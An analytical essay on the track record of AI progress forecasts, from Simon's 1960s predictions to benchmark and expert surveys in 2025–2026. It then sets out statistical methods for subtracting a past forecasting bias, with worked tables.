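For most of the field's history, critics complained that forecasts overestimated progress. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, claimed that machines that think, learn and create already existed. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) remarks on the extreme changes they expected within about ten years. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" within twenty years, but by 1985 no machine came close. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* traces the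 prediction to his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions made since the 1950s to see whether such optimism was typical. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, most commonly 15 to 25 years away, whenever the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, but they later agreed that this was wrong. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column about how people reached their predictions as one about who was an expert. Armstrong's reanalysis still found a cluster of dates, but a weaker one, with 36% of the predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% for researchers working on general AI and 27% for other AI researchers.

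Selection effects may partly explain the early optimism. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. When Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in the early 1970s, almost all expected human-level computing to take at least twenty years, and many said fifty or more. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* takes this as a sign that researchers moved quickly from extreme early optimism to something like present-day views.

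People have already proposed correcting AI forecasts for this history. Muehlhauser (2016) considered whether forecasters should adjust their views of AI for patterns in earlier predictions, prompted by the argument that the field had repeatedly been over-hyped. A forecaster who corrected for past hype when predicting benchmark scores in 2021 would have lowered forecasts that were already too low.

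The two records differ in what was predicted as well as when. Simon was predicting human-level AI decades ahead, while Hypermind's forecasters were predicting test scores a few years ahead, and people could be too optimistic about one and too pessimistic about the other at the same time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) suggests that most early forecasts failed because their targets were vague. It gives one exception, a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which extended the trend in computer chess ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would surpass the world champion in 1997. That forecast, like benchmark forecasts, concerned a measured skill, and it was not too pessimistic.

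### How much should a few surprises change?

A commenter on Lifland's retrospective argued that since the forecasts all seemed to be wrong in the same direction, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected. Lifland disagreed, because he didn't want to change his mind much over a few data points and because Dillon had found that Metaculus forecasters had, if anything, expected too much progress. He thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh Dillon's finding.

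Part of this disagreement is about how many independent outcomes there are. Suppose forecasters are either unbiased, so that half of all outcomes exceed their median, or have a lasting bias, so that 80% do. Each independent outcome above the median then multiplies the odds of a lasting bias by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Someone who starts at even odds would be 87% confident of a lasting bias after four such outcomes, but only about 65% confident if the four count as just 1.3 independent outcomes. Lifland's caution was therefore reasonable based on MATH and MMLU alone. Prieto's results, published a year later, make a bias on benchmarks considerably more likely. They also weaken the case for a general bias about AI, because forecasts on the other subjects erred in the opposite direction.

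The commenter's argument also needs a second step, from test scores to human-level AI. Neither tournament tests that step, and Simon's record suggests overestimation instead. Lifland said he had no good method for turning a surprise on MATH into a new date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He moved his median from roughly 2060 to 2050, using an approach he called brittle.

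His caution hurt his accuracy more on a milestone closer to the evidence. After the MATH result, he moved his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

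## Did forecasters stop underestimating once they had seen the misses?

Lifland moved his date for an AI gold medal 14 years earlier, but his original date turned out to be 22 years too late. Many other forecasters have also raised their forecasts since 2022, after the early misses, but not by enough. Accuracy has varied considerably between groups. A crowd of people who follow AI closely was nearly unbiased on benchmark scores for 2025, and some of its boldest members expected too much progress. Late that year, a panel of leading experts made an error about as large as Hypermind's error on MATH.

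### The second round, 2022 to 2023

In July 2022, about two weeks after Hypermind's first forecasts resolved, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores in June 2023. He expected slightly too much progress on MATH, where the best score of 69.6% was at his 41st percentile, and slightly too little on MMLU, where GPT-4's score was at his 66th. Metaculus's volunteers gave similar but slightly higher forecasts, which Steinhardt judged marginally better than his own.

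Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August, so they could read Steinhardt's forecasts before settling on their own. They still missed MMLU badly for the second year running. Steinhardt had written publicly in July that their median of 72.5% for the best score anyone would report in the next eleven months seemed too low, because combining two existing systems would probably give 74.2%.

One person who took part in both Hypermind and the XPT suspected that Hypermind's forecasters knew less about AI, and that the least informed of them anchored on the current record shown on the website. Another reader of Steinhardt's review asked whether some of the forecasts were left over from the previous year. If so, part of the second miss isn't evidence about whether forecasters learned from the first, because some of them hadn't revisited the question.

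Two outcomes are too few to show that Steinhardt or Metaculus had no bias. Even if 80% of outcomes exceeded a forecaster's median, two independent outcomes would split, one above and one below, about a third of the time. Steinhardt also forecast the MATH score for 2024, with a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%. The best score at the end of that year was 94.8%, which was 14 points above his median, or about 1.5 in log-odds. The XPT experts' median was almost identical to his. Starting from Minerva's 50.3% instead of 7% gave Steinhardt an accurate forecast one year ahead, but he still expected too little progress over a longer period.

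The XPT's superforecasters also corrected only part of their error. They raised their forecasts after the MATH result, but the Forecasting Research Institute later found that language models had still scored significantly higher than the superforecasters anticipated. The XPT's experts did better, which surprised Steinhardt, who a year earlier had thought that experts were underestimating progress even more than Hypermind's crowd. He gave possible reasons other than learning for the difference. His earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the XPT's experts were asked for careful numbers and paid a little for accuracy, and experts who volunteer to register forecasts may be better at it than those who don't.

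### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the turn of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast what would happen in AI that year, and Epoch AI analysed the results. AI Digest recruited most respondents through X and its own newsletter. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

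The survey covered five benchmarks on AI research and development. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and o3 broke several records.

| Benchmark | Record at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Error | Error (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research tasks in machine learning) | 0.60, then 0.61 with o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | not applicable |
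| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points | −0.55 |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points | +1.03 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points | +0.03 |

The averages here exclude RE-Bench because its scores are not percentages. On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is a baseline set by human experts. On the other four benchmarks, the forecasts were too low by an average of 6.6 percentage points, or 0.27 in log-odds. Hypermind's four forecasts for June 2022 were too low by an average of 11.6 points, or 0.58 in log-odds. The average error had roughly halved. The errors varied so much that the later average was less than one standard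 error from zero, even if the four errors were independent.

Some of the outcomes are inexact. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. OSWorld's maintainers also rewrote most of its tasks in July 2025. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and other companies' newest models might have done better.

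The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath also combines two opposite errors. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people who answered before o3 and 275 who answered after it. According to Epoch AI, the earlier group's median was around 30% below the eventual score and the later group's was around 10% above it. The later group had seen the record rise from 2% to about 25%. Part of its overestimate arose because the 25% was OpenAI's own figure, while Epoch AI, whose tests decided the outcome, never measured o3 above 18.7%.

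Forecasters also expected too much on SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that coding suits reasoning models, that companies tune their systems for this test, and that scores climb quickly once models start to make progress on a benchmark. These were sensible lessons from MATH and MMLU, but here they led to a forecast of 88%. Epoch AI had run many models on the benchmark, and together they had solved only 87% of the problems, so a single system would have had to solve more than all of them combined. Faulty questions may also have held scores down, although Epoch AI doubted that this explained the gap.

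Respondents could add 80% intervals to their forecasts, and on average about 81% of the intervals for the five benchmarks contained the outcome. The share ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. So these forecasters were about as uncertain as they should have been, whereas most earlier groups had given ranges that were too narrow.

Respondents whose median date for human-level AI was 2030 or earlier forecast these scores slightly worse than the rest, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Staff of the AI Futures Project, a group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, ranked highly overall. But the three who published their results made their worst forecasts on SWE-bench Verified (one person) and RE-Bench (two), in each case by predicting too much progress. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) also found that measured progress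 in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the pace in the scenario.

None of this shows that individual forecasters learned. Few, if any, of these respondents are known to have forecast for Hypermind in 2021, and many were new to the field. A newsletter about AI progress attracts readers who already expect a lot of progress, so the bias may have shrunk because different people were answering.

### Risk levels and revenue in the same survey

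AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that model autonomy would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three happened. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

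A single event that happens after a 30% forecast is weak evidence of another underestimate. If forecasters give 30% to ten unrelated events and are right about the odds, around three will happen. Suppose we start by considering two possibilities equally likely: the crowd is unbiased on such questions, or events it rates at 30% really happen half the time. Seeing one such event raises our confidence in the second possibility only from 50% to 62.5%. If the three questions were independent and the forecasts unbiased, all three levels would rise about 12% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because one stronger model can raise several levels at once.

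The respondents' explanations are more informative than the single result. Many argued that models would struggle to invent novel threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of high risk by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training in a relevant field, and the respondents didn't expect that. The outcome also depends on a company's judgement of its own model, so it is a different kind of evidence from a test score.

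The same crowd did much worse on revenue. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew to about 4.8 times its starting level, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

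Respondents overestimated public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suspected that many people had picked a small round number.

### The expert panel's forecasts since 2025

LEAP, which began in the summer of 2025, asks over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public for forecasts. Its members could easily have known about the earlier misses. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked for the best score AI systems would reach by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%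 soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

A reader objected that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems that AI systems had solved. The objection has some force, because luck matters a lot with only 15 problems. A system with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in 20. If four such systems took the test independently, at least one would do so about one time in six.

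Later results make luck an unlikely explanation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. That is eight problems on a 15-problem test, and a system with a 14% success rate would solve that many about once in 3,000 attempts. The error between 14% and 53% is 1.94 in log-odds, the same as Hypermind's error on MATH. The experts were forecasting more than a year ahead, and AI systems passed the score they forecast within weeks.

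In August 2025, Todd, a LEAP panel member who writes about AI, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, and most of them had answered more than half a year before Todd. If the two surveys scored the benchmark in the same way, most LEAP members gave a lower number despite having more recent information and a later deadline, and the obvious difference between the two groups is their membership.

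Superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026. Todd reports that it had already reached $100 billion by July. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters did not expect large effects on employment or economic output by now, and they have been right.

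In LEAP's most recent benchmark results, the experts' median forecast for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, close to the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. Reaching 3.4 hours from the April record of 1.5 requires a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure that was already most of the way to 3.4 hours. The April record covered only models that METR had tested, so the increase doesn't mean that AI systems doubled their abilities in three weeks. Forecasters could have allowed for a stronger model that METR hadn't yet tested.

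The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes about one and a quarter doublings, roughly the same proportional increase as the experts expected during the rest of 2026, but their median date allows three to four years for it. The two medians may come from different people, but together they imply that progress is about to become much slower. Todd forecast about six hours by the end of 2026, consistent with a doubling roughly every four months.

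These early results exaggerate the panel's bias. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast for December 2026 that is too low may be proven wrong months early, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until December. Until all the questions resolve, nearly all the forecasts known to be wrong will be underestimates.

### Forecasters who graded themselves

Todd says he had made two mistakes by mid-2025. Progress on many measures had sped up in 2024, and because he wasn't sure this would last, many of his forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of the year and says his forecasts then became more accurate. The exception is his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by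 the end of 2026, which he now thinks may be too high, though the outcome could still fall within his interval.

In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in AI Digest's survey, scored ten forecasts she had made that January. She had given each of five tasks an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year, and each of five harder tasks a 20% chance. By 13 August, AI systems had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. She was unsure whether an AI system could organize a child's birthday party unaided, and a coherent four-minute video seemed close.

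AI agents had not clearly done any of the harder tasks, and they were far from being able to organize a wedding. They had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, so Cotra felt that they had "in spirit" beaten her forecast about writing a paper for a top journal, but other people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to publish them.

If Cotra's probabilities were right, about five of the ten tasks should happen by the end of 2026, and three or four by mid-August is close to that pace. But she judged that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% sooner than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and video and logistics roughly on schedule. Either way, the error is much smaller than those of 2021 and 2022. Cotra graded her own forecasts, with help from two AI models. When she made them, several people whose views she respects told her the forecasts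 were probably somewhat too optimistic about AI.

Todd and Cotra both follow AI progress for a living and chose to publish their scores, so they may have learned more than typical forecasters. AI Digest's second survey, which closed to new forecasts in January 2026 and covers outcomes at the end of that year, will be a better test.

### Later surveys, earlier dates

Forecast dates for human-level AI have also moved, although nobody can yet say whether the new dates are more accurate. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, asking when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the results of all four surveys.

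| Survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Researchers' forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 was released in that period. They may have seen little to correct, since Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the 2016 forecasts of specific milestones "just right" overall. The date then moved 17 years earlier over the next two surveys.

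The change might come from who responded, but not from the questions, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost all of them identical. In 2022 AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and in 2023 it expanded to six conferences and journals, so the 12-year jump between those surveys coincides with both ChatGPT and a change in the sample. The 2024 survey drew on six venues again, so its five-year shift is less likely to come from the choice of venues. But only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted responded, and the group that responds may differ from survey to survey.

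The choice of respondents could move the forecast date in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey probably included too few from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The wording of the question matters even more. AI Impacts also asked when machines could automate every occupation, and the median answer in 2024 was 2098, 56 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. That gap is about three times as large as the total revision since 2016.

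One forecast from the 2024 survey already looks much too late. Todd reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof and may need years to do so, but if it is correct, the forecast was off by about 28 years. The researchers answered the survey two years after ChatGPT's release and more than two years after the MATH result.

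On Metaculus, by contrast, the median date for general AI moved later between 2025 and 2026, even though AI systems were beating many benchmark forecasts. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, and anyone can join or stop updating, so the shift may also reflect changes in who was active. Still, a crowd's date for general AI does not always move earlier after repeated surprises on benchmarks.

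Accuracy on benchmarks also doesn't show which date for human-level AI is right. AI Digest's respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030, but those with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well. The AI Futures Project observed that it would be naive to conclude from the respondents' accuracy that AI is on course for 2030. Someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still think that tests are a poor guide to what is left to do.

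### What the same people did

LEAP most clearly separates learning from changes in who answers, because it asked the same people the same question in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. The question was how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

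The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both surveys. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' most common answer changed from AI would be a technology of the decade to it would be a technology of the century. Among members of the public who answered both surveys, the average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

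As a group, the same people raised their expectations, and the superforecasters, who had underestimated AI benchmarks more than experts in 2022, raised theirs about twice as much as the experts did. But about 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. A change in a 2040 forecast also can't show whether anyone has become more accurate, and people may have been reacting to nine months of AI news rather than to their own past errors.

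On the time-horizon question, the superforecasters' median date for eight-hour tasks is two years earlier than the experts', whereas in the XPT the experts expected faster progress. Superforecasters may have already corrected for their misses, so anyone who trusts them less on AI because of the XPT and shifts their new forecasts toward faster progress could be correcting for the same error twice.

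## How is a past bias subtracted, and when does that improve a forecast?

Subtracting a bias requires only a record of past errors, not a theory of what caused them. Economists developed the method in the 1960s, and both they and business forecasters still use it. When forecasters have underestimated progress, their average error (outcome minus forecast) is positive, so subtracting the bias means adding that average to the new forecast. This improves the forecast if the bias was large compared with the random variation in past errors and if most of it remains in the new forecast.

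### The basic correction

Suppose again that a panel's median forecast for a benchmark is 70%, and that its last five forecasts had errors of +24, −2, +4, +14 and +10 points, so they were too low by an average of 10 points.

To correct the new forecast, an analyst first chooses a scale, either percentage points or, if some scores are near 0% or 100%, log-odds. A median, unlike an average, can be converted between the two scales without distortion, because the median of the log-odds equals the log-odds of the median score.

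The analyst then averages the past errors and adds the average to the new median, which gives 80%. If the scale is log-odds, the analyst finally converts the shifted median back to a percentage.

The interval also has to widen, because five errors give only an estimate of the bias. Their standard deviation is about 10 points, so the standard error of their average is 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. With n independent past errors, uncertainty about the shift multiplies the variance of the forecast by 1 + 1/n, so five errors make the interval √1.2 times as wide, or about 10% wider. After the shift and the widening, a stated interval of 58% to 82% becomes 67% to 93%. With only one past error, the interval would need to be 41% wider.

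### When a constant bias is worth subtracting

Let b be the true bias and σ² the variance of the errors around it. If the panel leaves its forecast alone, the expected squared error is b² + σ². Subtracting the average past error removes b, but it also brings the luck in the past errors into the new forecast, so the expected squared error becomes σ² + σ²/n. Correction therefore helps only if

b² > σ²/n.

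For the correction to help, the true bias must be larger than the standard error of the average past error. With σ at 10 points, the bias must exceed 10 points with one past error, 4.5 points with five, and 2.2 points with twenty. These thresholds apply only if the errors are independent. Twenty errors with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones, so the bias would have to exceed about 8.5 points.

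If the panel's true bias is 10 points, subtracting the average of five past errors reduces the expected squared error from 200 to 120, so the typical error (its square root) falls from 14.1 points to 11.0.

Nobody knows the true bias, though, and chance tends to exaggerate it. The squared average of the past errors has an expected value of b² + σ²/n, so the analyst must subtract the squared standard error, σ²/n, to estimate b². That estimate passes the test only if the average is at least √2, or about 1.4, standard errors from zero. The panel's average is more than two standard errors from zero, so correction looks worthwhile if the bias is constant.

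This threshold is lower than the one for statistical significance. With only five errors, a conventional test at the 5% level requires the average error to be at least 2.8 standard errors from zero, and the panel's errors would fail it. *Debiasing forecasts* (Goodwin and Lawton, 2003) examined whether forecasters should run such a test before correcting, and found that this was unlikely to be advisable in most practical contexts, even when the test's assumptions held, and that always correcting was preferable. A significance test guards against finding a bias that doesn't exist, but ignoring a real bias also makes forecasts less accurate.

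*Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models* (Blanc, 2016) describes a more cautious 1990 study by Ilmakunnas, which advised correcting only if the corrected forecast was better at a high level of confidence or if the biases were likely to persist. The second condition matters most for AI forecasts. Always correcting is a good policy when the bias stays the same, but forecasters who read about their misses may change how they forecast.

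### Correcting the slope as well as the level

A constant shift fully corrects a set of forecasts only if they are all too low by the same amount. Suppose forecasters expected gains of 10, 20 and 30 points on three benchmarks, and the actual gains were 15, 30 and 45. The average error is 10 points, but adding 10 to each forecast makes the smallest 5 points too high and leaves the largest 5 points too low. Multiplying each forecast by 1.5 corrects all three. Forecasters make this kind of error when they can tell which benchmarks will improve most but underestimate every gain.

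A regression can find both kinds of error. It fits the line

outcome = α + β × forecast + random error

to past forecasts and outcomes. Economists call this the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, after Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. As Franses and de Bruijn (2016) explain, the usual test is whether α = 0 and β = 1, the values for unbiased forecasts. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applied it to quarterly surveys of American forecasters since 1968. The forecasts of inflation, which tended to be too low, did very badly, while those of several other variables did much better.

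The economist Henri Theil had proposed in 1966 that forecasters use the fitted line to correct new forecasts. The corrected forecast is α + β times the original one. His method comes from splitting the mean squared error into three parts:

(μ_A − μ_F)² + (σ_F − ρσ_A)² + (1 − ρ²)σ_A².

Here μ_A and μ_F are the means of the actual outcomes and the forecasts, σ_A and σ_F are their standard deviations, and ρ is their correlation. The first part is the constant bias. The second measures how far the forecasts vary too much or too little with the outcomes, as in the example of the three gains. The third is random error, which no straight-line correction can remove.

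Estimating a slope requires more data. Blanc shows that if forecasts and outcomes are normally distributed, estimating the correction from n past forecasts multiplies the random error by 1 + 1/(n−3). This adds a tenth to the random error with 13 past forecasts and doubles it with four. The smallest sample that makes correction worthwhile is the ratio of random error to the two bias terms, rounded up, plus three, so four benchmark questions are too few unless the bias is larger than the random error. Blanc concludes that 10 to 20 past forecasts are enough in most cases where the bias is substantial, but recommends more when the data are not normal.

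Two other problems are likely with AI benchmarks. First, ordinary regression minimizes squared errors, so one extreme result can shift the whole line. Minimizing absolute errors instead reduces the influence of extreme outcomes, but an unusually high or low forecast can still distort the line. Second, if forecasts and outcomes both rise steadily, they will be closely correlated regardless of the forecasters' skill, and Blanc proves that this makes an error in the slope harder to detect. Best scores on benchmarks only rise, so comparing forecast gains with actual gains is safer than comparing the scores themselves.

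### When the bias changes

Now suppose that the bias has changed by d since the past forecasts, so that the new forecast has a bias of b + d. Left alone, its expected squared error is (b+d)² + σ². Full subtraction removes the old bias b and leaves d, for an expected squared error of d² + σ² + σ²/n. Correction now helps only if

b² + 2bd > σ²/n.

If the forecasters have removed half their bias, d is −b/2 and the left side is zero, so full subtraction cannot help, however many past errors there are. For example, if the panel's bias has fallen from 10 points to 5, adding 10 points turns a forecast that is 5 points too low into one that is 5 points too high. Even a perfect estimate of the old bias would leave the forecast equally far off, and any uncertainty in that estimate makes the corrected forecast worse.

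Blanc finds the same boundary for Theil's correction when the slope is right and only the average error changes. Ignoring estimation error, the original and corrected forecasts are equally accurate when the bias has changed by as much as remains. A large bias is therefore safer to correct than a small one, because forecasters have to reduce it by more before correction does harm.

The bias can also grow if progress accelerates and forecasters don't notice. In that case d is positive, and full subtraction helps more than before but still leaves a bias of d.

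Forecasters can deal with a changing bias by giving recent errors more weight. Goodwin (1997), *Adjusting Judgemental Extrapolations using Theil's Method and Discounted Weighted Regression*, tested this in an experiment where 100 people extended series of numbers by judgement. Theil's original method seriously reduced accuracy on some series, and Goodwin warns that under changing conditions it can correct for biases that no longer apply. The version that gives recent errors more weight performed well under a wide range of conditions and never made the forecasts significantly worse.

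Discounting older errors, however, makes the average less precise. If each error gets half the weight of the one that came after it, five independent errors give an average only as precise as 2.8 equally weighted ones would. Someone with hundreds of monthly sales forecasts can tolerate this loss, but AI forecasters usually have one or two rounds of annual results. Discounting also cannot detect a change since the latest outcome. If a panel learns from its errors before its next forecast, no weighting of those errors can show how much it learned.

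### Subtracting part of the bias

An analyst doesn't have to choose between subtracting everything and nothing. If b_new is the bias in the new forecast, subtracting a fraction k of the average past error gives an expected squared error of

(b_new − kb)² + k²σ²/n + σ².

The first term is the bias that remains, and the second is the luck that comes in with the correction. The fraction that minimizes the total is

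k = b·b_new/(b² + σ²/n).

This fraction is less than one even if the bias hasn't changed, because some of the average past error is probably luck. If the bias has shrunk, the fraction is proportionally smaller. It exceeds one only if the bias has grown enough to outweigh the uncertainty. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when the formula is applied to the panel with a past bias of 10 points, a standard deviation of 10 and five independent past errors.

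| Bias in the new forecast | Subtract nothing | Subtract half | Subtract all | Subtract the best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 14.1 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 10.8 (83%) |
| 5 points | 11.2 | 10.2 | 12.0 | 10.2 (42%) |
| None | 10.0 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 10.0 (0%) |

If the panel has removed half its bias, the best correction is 42% of the 10-point past bias, which raises the forecast from 70% to about 74%. An analyst rarely knows how much bias remains, but in this example subtracting half of the past bias always keeps the typical error within 1.4 points of the minimum. The error can be as much as 3.3 points above the minimum when subtracting nothing, and 4.8 when subtracting everything.

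Subtracting any fraction of the past bias smaller than twice the best fraction improves the forecast. With plenty of past data, subtracting half the bias helps if more than a quarter of it remains, but subtracting all of it helps only if more than half remains. With only the panel's five errors, subtracting half helps if at least about 3 of the 10 points remain.

The past errors provide estimates of b and σ, but b_new depends on what the forecasters have done since, so part of the correction is a judgement about them. More recent results from the same forecasters would help, as would a record of how they changed their forecasts after seeing the old errors.

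### Intercept corrections in economics

Economists face a similar problem when a statistical model keeps missing in one direction. They can use an intercept correction, which adds recent errors to the constant in the model's equation. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, worked out when this should help. If the constant has shifted once, before the forecast begins, adding the latest error at every future step removes the bias. If nothing has shifted, the correction creates no bias but increases the variance of the forecast error. The variance doubles one step ahead, as the factor of 1 + 1/n implies for a single past error, and more than doubles several steps ahead.

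Clements and Hendry tested the method on a model of British wages, prices and unemployment, estimated on data through 1979. The relationship between the three seems to have changed in the 1980s, after a recession and a change in economic policy, and the model's forecasts of earnings were too high. To correct the wage and price forecasts, they added either the latest quarterly error or the average of the latest four. The table shows some of their results for 1980 to 1993, converted to approximate percentages. The typical error combines the average error and the standard deviation.

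| Forecast | Correction | Average error | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings, one year ahead | None | −3.6 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| | Latest error | −0.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| | Average of four | −1.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Earnings, three years ahead | None | −8.9 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| | Latest error | −3.2 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| | Average of four | −4.1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Prices, three years ahead | None | −5.5 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
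| | Latest error | +0.5 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| | Average of four | +0.1 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

Both corrections greatly reduced the average error, but that didn't always make the forecasts more accurate. Three years ahead, averaging four errors almost eliminated the bias in the price forecasts, yet the typical error rose from 7.4% to 10.6%. The model added the correction again every quarter, so any mistake in estimating it accumulated. Correcting an AI capability forecast by a bias measured in points per year has the same problem. If the estimated bias is off by 3 points a year, the correction to a five-year forecast will be off by 15 points.

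Clements and Hendry also tried adding the correction only in the first quarter, and considered versions that fade over time. The one-off correction hardly affected the variance, but most of its effect on the bias was short-lived. A fading correction suits a bias that forecasters are likely to notice and remove. If the bias comes from a lasting change that their forecasting method doesn't account for, a constant correction fits better.

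The comparison also depended on whether Clements and Hendry judged the forecasts by the variables' levels or by changes in them. When they used changes, one-off corrections were less useful than constant ones. They warn against judging a method on a single transformation of the data.

Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, describe intercept corrections and similar methods as insurance. The forecaster accepts more variable errors in exchange for protection against a long run of errors in the same direction. They say that intercept correction is widely used, but that many past forecasts failed despite it and that it can make forecasts worse when the process tends to reverse by itself. These methods help most when lasting shifts are frequent and are large compared with ordinary variation.

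### Correcting the 2025 forecasts with the errors of 2022

The table below illustrates the method on AI benchmarks by using the Hypermind errors of June 2022 to correct the AI Digest forecasts for 2025. It is not a published result. Hypermind's four errors ranged from −0.18 to +1.94 in log-odds and averaged 0.58, with a standard error of 0.47. The table adds 0.58 to the log-odds of each of AI Digest's median forecasts, again leaving out RE-Bench.

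| Benchmark | Median forecast | Corrected forecast | Outcome | Error before (log-odds) | Error after (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 74% | 82% | +1.03 | +0.44 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 73% | 72.6% | +0.57 | −0.01 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 93% | 80.9% | −0.55 | −1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 54% | 40.7% | +0.03 | −0.55 |

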